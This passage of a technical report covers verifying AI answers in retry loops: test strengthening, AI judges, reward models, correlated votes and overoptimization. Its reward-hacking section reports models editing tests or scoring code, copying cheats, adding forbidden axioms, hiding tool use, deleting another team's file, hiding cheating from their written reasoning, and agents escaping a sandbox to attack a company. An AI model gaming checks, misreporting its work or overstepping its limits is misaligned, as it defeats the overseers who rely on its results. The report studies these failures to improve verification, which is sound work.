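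*Property-based tests* don't need a correct solution. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and the software tries many random inputs. Whether the test catches an error depends on the property chosen. For example, leap years repeat in a 400-year cycle, but the faulty leap-year program would pass a test of this property because its answers also repeat every 400 years. Requiring exactly 97 leap years in every 400 would expose the error, because the faulty program counts 100.

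### How much the added tests catch

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how far such strengthening goes. They first searched SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training AI models, for tests that reject correct fixes, and found them in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. In one sample, such tests appeared in 74% of the tasks that a small model failed in all eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A long run of failures can therefore be a sign that the tests are at fault.

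They then selected 512 tasks that had passed this audit or that they had repaired, and collected 1,854 different test-passing patches from the small model. They counted a patch as wrong if two AI models both judged it wrong and a script showed that it had broken something that worked in both the original code and the developer's version. They counted 484 patches, or 26.1%, as wrong. The real share could be higher, because the rule misses patches that fix an issue only partly. It could also be lower, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12.

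The team turned the scripts that had exposed the errors into new tests. To avoid rejecting correct patches, they kept only the tests that accepted every passing patch they had not counted as wrong. The remaining 493 tests rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches, which lowered the share of passing patches that were wrong from 26% to 14%.

The other 220 still passed, even though the team had a script that showed each one was wrong. The team could add no tests on 81 tasks, usually because the developer's patch was the only correct one that passed, so they had no other correct patch to check that a new test wasn't too strict. In a task from pydantic, a data-checking library, five of the seven passing patches were wrong. The team discarded four of the five new tests because they rejected patches that might have been right, and the remaining test caught only one of the five wrong patches.

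The new tests did worse on patches that the model wrote later, during training. In a sample of these, they rejected only 22 of 87 wrong patches. Another 45 belonged to tasks without new tests, and the remaining 20 passed the new tests.

### Proving that code is correct

*Formal verification* covers every input, including those no tester thought of. The programmer states precisely what the program should do and proves that it does it, as Alkassar and colleagues did for their matching checker. A proof checker then replaces the test suite, and false acceptances become very rare.

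As with theorems in Lean, the specification can still be wrong. If it defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, the faulty program can be proved correct. For the Django patch, the specification would have to define what happens when the password isn't text, the case the original test left out.

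## AI judges, reward models and asking more than once

No program can decide whether a proof written in ordinary English is right, or whether an answer to a new chemistry question is. To decide whether to retry, people use AI models as judges, or ask the same model several times and look for agreement. These checks can be used on almost any kind of answer, but they often accept wrong ones. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much repeating the check helps.

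### Verdicts, scores and agreement

An *AI judge* is a language model that takes a question and an answer and classifies the answer as right or wrong. Some judges give a grade instead, and the user decides which grades count as a pass. Setting up a judge takes only a prompt, which may include a correct solution and a marking scheme.

A *reward model* gives each answer a score. Developers usually start from a language model, make it output a number instead of text, and train it on answers that people have compared or marked as right or wrong. The scores have no fixed meaning, so the user has to choose a threshold for accepting an answer. The user can, for example, collect answers whose correctness is known and find the score that only 5% of the wrong ones exceed. AI judges need a similar set of answers to measure how often they accept correct and wrong ones.

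A system can check an answer without a second model by drawing several answers to the same question and accepting one if enough of them match. This works only for answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

### How often judges accept wrong answers

Published error rates vary widely. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists some for mathematics. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judges on 200 written solutions to Olympiad problems, which experts had graded from 0 to 7. A grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The judges also saw a correct solution to each problem.

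| Verifier and task | Correct answers accepted (τ) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge, MATH-500 (*Checking the Checkers*) | 84% | 34% |
| A judge picked at random from eight, MATH-500 (Iyengar) | 93% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, written proofs (Grayzel) | 93% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, written proofs (Grayzel) | 89% | 18% |
| The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, artificially corrupted answers (*Checking the Checkers*) | 61% | 2% |

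The rates for Claude and Gemini are calculated from their published agreement with the experts. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted about 53 of the 57 good proofs and 25 of the 143 others, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is good by about 5. If only one proof in ten is good, 37% of the proofs it accepts will be good. Each verdict cost 16 cents, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, judged about as accurately for a hundredth of the price, so cost is not the main obstacle to using such judges in a retry loop.

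When AI judges make mistakes, they usually accept work they should reject. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. In *OSReward* (2026), the share was 88% for judges that look at screenshots to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. These judges accepted 20% of failed attempts on short tasks and 37% on tasks of more than 16 steps. The rate was higher on long tasks because the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete.

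Some apparent false acceptances by an AI judge are really errors in the grading it is compared with. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the reference answers to mathematics problems and compared its verdicts on 997 responses with those of a strict grading program. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the program had rejected, and rejected one that the program had accepted. A person examined 22 cases in which the program had failed to read the answer and found that the program was wrong in 21, for example because the answer was in a different algebraic form. But GPT-5.5 also gave credit for unfinished work.

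Subtle errors in proofs are harder to detect. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. They compared AI and expert grades on 48 of these altered solutions using a *weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. The kappa between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these, which a person checking an AI system's answer to a new problem usually doesn't have, the best score was 0.53.

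All these judges are older than GPT-6, and newer models may do better. In the study of Lean translations described earlier, two newer models overturned most of GPT-5.2's rejections. That is evidence that newer models reject fewer correct answers, but precision on hard questions depends mostly on how often a judge accepts wrong answers.

### Reward models on hard questions

A verifier matters most in a retry loop when the generator rarely answers correctly, but many reward models are close to useless on such questions. Bae tested nine of them on GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly less than 20% of the time. Each reward model scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one between 44% and 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

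Raising the threshold doesn't fix this. The most informative reward model on MATH-500 accepted only 15% of correct answers there at its strictest threshold. It did even worse on GPQA, where it accepted 3% of correct answers at a threshold that let through 5% of wrong ones, so an answer it accepted was less likely to be right than one picked at random. A good record in one subject doesn't carry over to another. The other reward models that Bae tried as verifiers accepted only 2% or 3% of correct answers at thresholds that let through about 1% of wrong ones. These open reward models judged a small generator from 2024, so the results may not apply to the best current systems.

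### Asking more judges

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would soon remove nearly all of them. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A majority of nine judges would then accept 99.9% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, and a majority of 25 would accept less than 0.1% of wrong ones.

Real judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% if the judges had erred independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

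Statisticians often express this as a number of *effective votes*. If the errors of any two of n judges have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the panel is worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 votes, even when all ten agreed. These numbers describe how much information the average vote carries, and they don't directly give the error rate of a majority.

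Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less if it has a consistent bias. In a study by Ospanov and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was given a correct solution and a marking scheme, and its grades were still 1.35 points too high on average. Taking the most common of 16 grades gave a result 1.38 points too high. They used a low temperature, so the 16 grades were probably very similar anyway.

### When more votes lower precision

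More votes can make accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar models each answer as having its own chance of passing a single call to a judge. If that chance is above one half, a majority vote over many calls almost always accepts the answer, and if it is below one half, the vote almost always rejects it. Voting therefore makes the verdict on each answer more consistent, even when the verdict is wrong.

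Precision depends on the ratio of τ to f, so what matters is which of the two grows faster. Iyengar proves that for any one question, a majority of k calls gives lower precision than a single call exactly when

f with k calls/f with one call > τ with k calls/τ with one call

In his example, 40% of answers are correct. Nine out of ten correct answers pass every call, and the others never pass. Among the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass each call with probability 0.75, while the other 40% pass with probability 0.05. With one call, f is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.47. With many calls, the convincing answers always pass and the others never do, so f rises to 0.6. Since τ stays at 0.9, precision falls:

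| Calls per answer | τ | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.470 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.509 | 0.541 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.571 | 0.513 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

Precision can improve even when f rises, as long as τ rises by a larger factor. Suppose the wrong answers are the same but every correct answer passes each call with probability 0.6. With many calls, τ then rises from 0.6 to 1, and precision improves from 0.460 to 0.526.

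Iyengar tested the condition on real verdicts, sending each call to one of the eight judges at random. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine multiplied f by 1.052 and τ by 1.026, so the judges narrowly met the condition. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely changed. The share of problems answered correctly moved by at most 0.3 points, so most of the money spent on the eight extra calls was wasted.

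On GPQA the judges did not meet the condition. Making nine calls per answer lowered f by a quarter and raised τ by 7%, and precision improved on 86% of the questions. With 64 answers to choose from, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 points. But when answers and checks shared a budget, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best split, because it left too little of the budget for new answers. Making one call per answer scored 2.6 points below the best split.

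Anyone can test the condition on a sample of answers known to be right or wrong, but average rates can mislead. When Iyengar used the same τ and f for every GPQA question, his formula predicted a gain of 10 points instead of 4.8. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and his forecast was accurate only after he accounted for this.

### Judges from different model families

Additional votes are more useful when the judges are less similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they came from different families. With these correlations, nine judges from one family are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and nine from different families are equivalent to 2.4. The full panel of 21 was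 equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was still more accurate than any single judge.

The benefit depends on the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear difference between model families on one dataset, but concluded that changing the family, the prompt or the training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors. Judges from different companies may still accept the same wrong argument.

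### Weighting judges by their accuracy

A simple vote gives the worst judge as much influence as the best. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 judges and reward models whose success at picking correct answers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting them based on a large set of labeled answers did up to 11.2 points better than a plain average, but such labels are expensive.

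Their system, Weaver, avoids most of this expense by estimating each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose verifiers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, and make independent mistakes. A and B are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, so they agree on 74% of answers. A and C agree on 58%, and B and C on 56%.

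We can calculate judge A's accuracy from these three percentages without knowing which answers are right. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each of these numbers is the product of the two judges' values of 2a − 1, where a is a judge's accuracy. A's value squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, or 0.64. If A is better than chance, its value is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.

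The accuracies then determine the weights. A verdict from A changes the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 9, one from B by a factor of 4, and one from C by a factor of 1.5. If A accepts an answer and both B and C reject it, the odds rise by a factor of 9/(4 × 1.5), or 1.5, even though a majority vote would have rejected the answer.

Weaver also has to turn scores into yes/no votes and discard the weakest verifiers. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate what share of answers is correct. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the answers Weaver chose were correct 87.7% of the time on average across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an improvement of 17.1% over averaging the scores and 13.5% over voting on the answers. They also trained a single small model to imitate the combined score.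 It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

The estimates assume that verifiers' errors are independent, given whether the answer is right, but the studies of judges' errors contradict this. Judges that share mistakes agree more often, so the method can overestimate their accuracy. This may partly explain why, in the comparison described earlier, Weaver's highest-scored answers on GPQA were right less often than answers that a single judge had accepted.

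### Requiring every judge to agree

A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if all the judges do, and to retry or abstain otherwise. Grayzel tested this with three inexpensive open models on 1,000 written proofs, of which experts had passed 341. A majority vote accepted 91% of the good proofs and 16% of the others. Requiring all three to accept lowered these rates to 78% and 7%. Precision, the share of accepted proofs that were good, rose from 74.4% to 85.5%. In a retry loop, the stricter rule would need about 17% more attempts to accept a good proof. Precision also rose by about ten points on a separate set of 435 proofs, but the stricter rule accepted only 59% of the good ones.

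Shared errors also limit the benefit of unanimity. All three models accepted 45 of the 659 bad proofs, compared with the roughly 3 expected if their errors had been independent. Dropping one of the models, Gemma-4-31B, would have changed the verdict on only one proof. However, 32 of the 45 were close calls that the experts had graded 4 or 5 out of 7.

Whether unanimity helps depends on how consistently correct answers pass. In Iyengar's example, where most correct answers pass every call, requiring an answer to pass all nine calls lowers f to 4.5% and raises precision to 93%. But if correct answers pass each call with probability 0.6, only 1% of them pass all nine, and precision drops to 13%.

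### Questioning an answer before accepting it

We can also ask a judge to question the answer instead of giving another verdict. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a method for this called *Prover-Verifier Deliberation*, which borrows the exchange of challenges and replies from interactive proofs. It doesn't guarantee soundness, because both sides are ordinary language models that can make mistakes.

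One model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover must defend the claim and may change its answer. This continues for up to 12 turns. The system returns an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

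The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. We can work out τ and f from the published accuracies:

| Model and check | Questions accepted | Precision | τ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84% | 84% | 52% |
| The same, with at least one challenge required | 65% | 90% | 73% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, questioned by GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 98% | 54% | 5% |
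| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of eight samples agree | 72% | 92% | 79% | 36% |

Without a required challenge, Haiku accepted about half of Sonnet's wrong answers. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only about one wrong answer in twenty, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. For Sonnet, checking whether eight samples agreed gave higher precision than either form of questioning, although it took eight calls per question instead of three to six.

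A verifier that knows too little can do worse than no verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right 15% of the time, and the rest 22%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers on topics it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, accepted answers were right 59% of the time and the rest 31%. On the 25 engineering questions, however, the answers accepted in this pairing were right less often than the rest.

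Ospanov and colleagues use a related idea for grading proofs. Their method asks a model to argue for each of the eight possible grades. The model then rates how fair these arguments are, returning most often to the promising grades. With Gemini 3 Pro, the method reached a weighted kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for taking the most common of 16 grades, and cut average overgrading from 1.38 points to 0.34. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of something new.

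### Voting on the answers

*Self-consistency* returns the most common of several answers without using a judge. As the number of samples grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the answer the model gives most often. More samples therefore help if that answer is right, but otherwise make the vote more likely to fail.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote over 100 answers picks the right one only about 11% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 almost never does. With a sound verifier, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of finding the right answer.

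Voting therefore can't be right more often than the model's most common answer is. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this limit using 256 answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%, and its accuracy levelled off after about 64 answers. Iyengar reports a similar gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where voting stayed near 43% while the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%.

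A right answer can win the vote without a majority. More than half of the vote's successes were won this way, since Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. The ceiling on voting accuracy is also higher for stronger models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that voting was right on 87% of problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

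Returning an answer only when all the samples agree avoids many of these errors, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples for 12 of the 198 questions. Haiku's questioning, with at least one challenge required, failed to confirm 8 of those 12 answers. Of the 107 answers that passed both checks, 96.3% were right.

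## Answers produced to pass the check

People usually measure how often a verifier accepts wrong answers by testing it on models' ordinary mistakes. A low error rate on that sample doesn't satisfy the conversion theorem, whose third premise, soundness, must hold for every possible answer, including one designed to pass. Apart from rare kernel bugs, proof checkers meet this standard. Software tests, AI judges and reward models have only an average error rate, which depends on which wrong answers they are given.

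For example, the last-digit check for factoring 8,633 had an f of 0.2. If a generator always picked two numbers whose product ends in 3, f would be 1, even with the same verifier.

### A worked case

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The developers then train the model on the verifier's verdicts. The success rate stays at 30%, but the model now makes more of the mistakes that the verifier misses, and f rises to 0.2. These are the averages for 1,000 attempts:

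| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 270 | 270 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 140 |
| Share of attempts accepted | 28% | 41% |
| Precision | 95% | 66% |

The developers may mistake this for progress, because the verifier accepts more answers than before. If they still assume that f is 0.02, they will conclude that the success rate has risen from 30% to 44%.

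### Retrying, training and aiming for acceptance

Retrying alone doesn't cause this shift, because every attempt comes from the same distribution. A limited number of retries also can't make a very rare answer common. If a particular wrong answer that fools the verifier comes up once in a million attempts, a loop of up to 1,000 attempts returns it at most 0.1% of the time.

Training on the check's verdicts has no such limit, because it changes how likely the model is to give each answer. If each round of training doubles the odds of that one-in-a-million answer, then after twenty rounds the model gives it about half the time.

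A model may also write an answer to pass the check rather than to be correct. For example, a coding agent that can read the tests may write a program that handles only the tested inputs. It can do this even with tests that were not used to train it, so the check's error rate on other models' ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how often it will accept this model's wrong answers.

### Picking the highest score

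Selection becomes riskier when the system returns the highest-scored of n answers, a method called *best-of-n*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgment, and trained "proxy" reward models on its labels. When they optimized answers against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

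Their formulas use a distance d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score is roughly d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n, so the gain also falls slowly after the peak. If the gold score peaks at 100 answers, choosing from 10,000 loses about a quarter of the peak gain, and the gain would reach zero at about five million.

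For reinforcement learning, the gain is roughly d(a − b ln d), and training can push d much higher than best-of-n can in practice. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point is a common safeguard, but in these experiments it did not measurably improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance.

Later work found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found, in an experiment with a very small model and movie reviews, that best-of-n became less reliable on hard prompts as n grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers, which a reward model is more likely to misjudge. All these studies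 measure quality with automatic scores, so the turning point could differ with human judges.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. It learned to hover in front of the ball instead, which fooled the human judge.

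Language models now game automatic checks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score. In one comparison that Rogero reproduces, instructions against cheating did not reduce it. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

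Training appears to be part of the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Rogero, the results link reinforcement learning to more reward hacking. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gave o3 conflicting information about what its users wanted and what its grader would reward. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favored the grader.

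*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating inflates scores by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises. A model passed by submitting a secret string that it was supposed to obtain by breaking into a test system. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but an audit of every run showed that the models had solved only 26.1% of the exercises without cheating. The other passes involved shortcuts such as finding a published solution online. If only honest solutions count as correct, the check's precision was 63%. With the strictest of three prompts, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

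The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates in its own cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that these rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

Whether cheating matters depends on what the user wants. Rogero cites an audit by the company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed. Those solutions may satisfy someone who only wants the bug fixed, but they make the score much weaker evidence that the model can fix new bugs.

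### Learning from rejected cheats

With an unsound verifier, showing a model its rejected answers can raise f. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see their teammates' work (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

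Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen none. A retry loop that shows agents earlier failed attempts should therefore leave out any cheats.

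### When the model writes the statement too

A proof checker leaves little room for cheating if the user supplies the statement. But if the model writes both the statement and the proof, it can make the statement easier to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion that might or might not follow. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion or its negation. If Lean rejected the code, they could revise it.

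When the models did both steps at once, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. In one test, they asked a model to prove a conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. If the premises are consistent and translated faithfully, at most one of these proofs is possible. On the larger set of 203 problems, each model proved both on 7 to 11 problems, depending on the instructions, but no more than four remained after problems that themselves contained errors were excluded. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

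When a first stage fixed the axioms and a second stage had to supply the proof, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, although the prompt told it not to change them. In 59 of the 105 cases analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after failed proof attempts. The design may have encouraged it, because the second stage could not correct a bad translation from the first.

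A program can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added any, but its mistranslations were harder to detect. In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the fact that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the point that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and an AI judge missed the mistranslation.

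### How often current models cheat

The best recent models cheat much less often than these studies might suggest. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the results of 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range. These are nine of the 20 models:

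| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the differences are large, and they show that a very capable model doesn't have to cheat often. Studies disagree on whether stronger models cheat more. Rogero cites two that found they generally do, each with one developer's models as an exception, and one that found the opposite.

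A cheating rate differs from f because it counts cheating in all runs and leaves out honest mistakes that pass. Gray Swan's definition also includes harmful shortcuts that have little to do with a verifier. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

The rate also depends on the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would test its "ability" and left a chess program available to it. The model used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed doing so. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five games. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from unclear instructions.

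Even a low cheating rate can matter in a retry loop. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer (τ = 1) and every cheat, but no other wrong answer. If 30% of attempts are correct (p = 0.3), precision is 97%. If only 1% are correct, precision falls to 56%. On a question the model can't solve, the loop has a 55% chance of accepting a cheat within 100 attempts. The cheating rate on such questions may be higher than 0.8%, since Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

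### Checks that training never uses

A *held-out check* is one that plays no part in training the model or choosing its answers. Suppose many answers are equally good, and a reward model's score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of 10 scores is then about 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 points too high, an effect called the *winner's curse*. A second reward model, held out and with independent errors, would score the chosen answer correctly on average, so the gap between the two scores shows how much of the apparent gain is due to error.

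This works only if the two checks have different blind spots, and AI judges often share theirs. A held-out check also loses its value once developers use it to guide training, even indirectly, by repeatedly keeping the version of the model that does best on it.

Developers can also retrain the verifier on the wrong answers it has accepted. In the prover-verifier games described earlier, training the two models in turn made the verifier harder to fool. But each round covers only the tricks found so far, and the generator then trains against the new verifier. Rogero reports that penalizing specific patterns of cheating during training reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Penalizing signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning can backfire, because the cheating may continue without appearing in the reasoning.

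A sound checker avoids this contest. The error bound for Freivalds' check, for instance, holds however long a generator trains against it, provided the generator can only submit answers and can't edit the checker or read the secret random column. The checker should therefore run on a separate system that the generator can't reach. Even then, isolation can fail. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer.

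### Spot checks by people

Where no sound checker exists, people can review a random sample of accepted answers. In the worked case, about 1 in 20 accepted answers was wrong before training and 7 in 20 afterward. If a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks 20 accepted answers and raises an alarm when at least four are wrong, they have a 95% chance of noticing the change and a less than 2% chance of a false alarm. Ruling out rare errors takes a much larger sample, because to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the reviewer has to check about 300 and find no errors.

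Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when a model has learned to write convincing wrong answers. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. The benchmark therefore plants loopholes in its tasks that a program can monitor, so nobody has to judge whether a model used one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but it can't count cheating through loopholes nobody knows about.

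## Open-ended answers: checking the parts, and what that leaves out

Suppose a town council asks an AI model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. No program can decide whether the answer is right, and two transport experts might disagree about it. The same is true of most advice, plans and research. Usually the best available method is to split the answer into parts that someone can check, such as the price of a bus or its range in winter, and retry each part until it passes.

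### Retrying parts instead of the whole

Suppose a report has m parts, and each attempt at a part is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The whole report is then correct with probability q^m. If we can only accept or reject the whole report, we need 1/q^m reports on average, or m/q^m attempts at parts. If we check each part separately and keep the ones that pass, each part takes 1/q attempts on average, for a total of m/q.

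If a report has 20 parts and each is independently right with probability q = 0.9, the whole report is right only 12% of the time. Redoing the whole report until every part is right takes about 164 attempts at a part on average, while retrying each part separately takes about 22. With 100 parts, retrying the whole report takes about 3.8 million attempts and retrying each part takes about 111.

Some of this saving comes from catching errors early, and the rest from keeping the parts that are already right. If we check each part as the model writes it, but restart the whole report whenever we find an error, the model writes an average of 72 parts to finish a 20-part report.

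### How errors in the parts add up

These figures assume that the check never accepts a wrong part. If 1% of accepted parts are wrong, all 20 parts are right only 82% of the time, since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. For 100 parts, the figure is 37%. To be 99% sure that all 20 are right, we can tolerate only about one wrong part in every 2,000 accepted.

If the verifier is equally reliable on both, checking parts still works better than checking the whole. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 12% of whole reports are right and it judges each report as a whole, 71% of the reports it accepts are right. If it judges each part instead, 99.4% of accepted parts are right, and all 20 are right 88% of the time. But the parts have to be easy for the model. If q is 0.5, all 20 accepted parts are right only 34% of the time.

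The errors may not be independent either. If each of 20 accepted parts is wrong 1% of the time, the share of reports with no errors can range from 80%, if no report contains two errors, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of reports. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes how errors in AI systems that work out sales tax can cluster on the same hard cases, which raises the share of fully correct answers, while mistakes in handing work from one model to the next can lower it.

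Mistakes also spread when later parts build on earlier ones. In tests with Claude, *OrchestraBench* (2026) found that errors of meaning spread further in longer chains of tasks, with its measure of spread rising from 0.93 in three-step chains to 4.67 in seven-step chains. Failures of software tools didn't spread at all, perhaps because a failed tool usually produces a visible error message.

### Verifiers for unfinished answers

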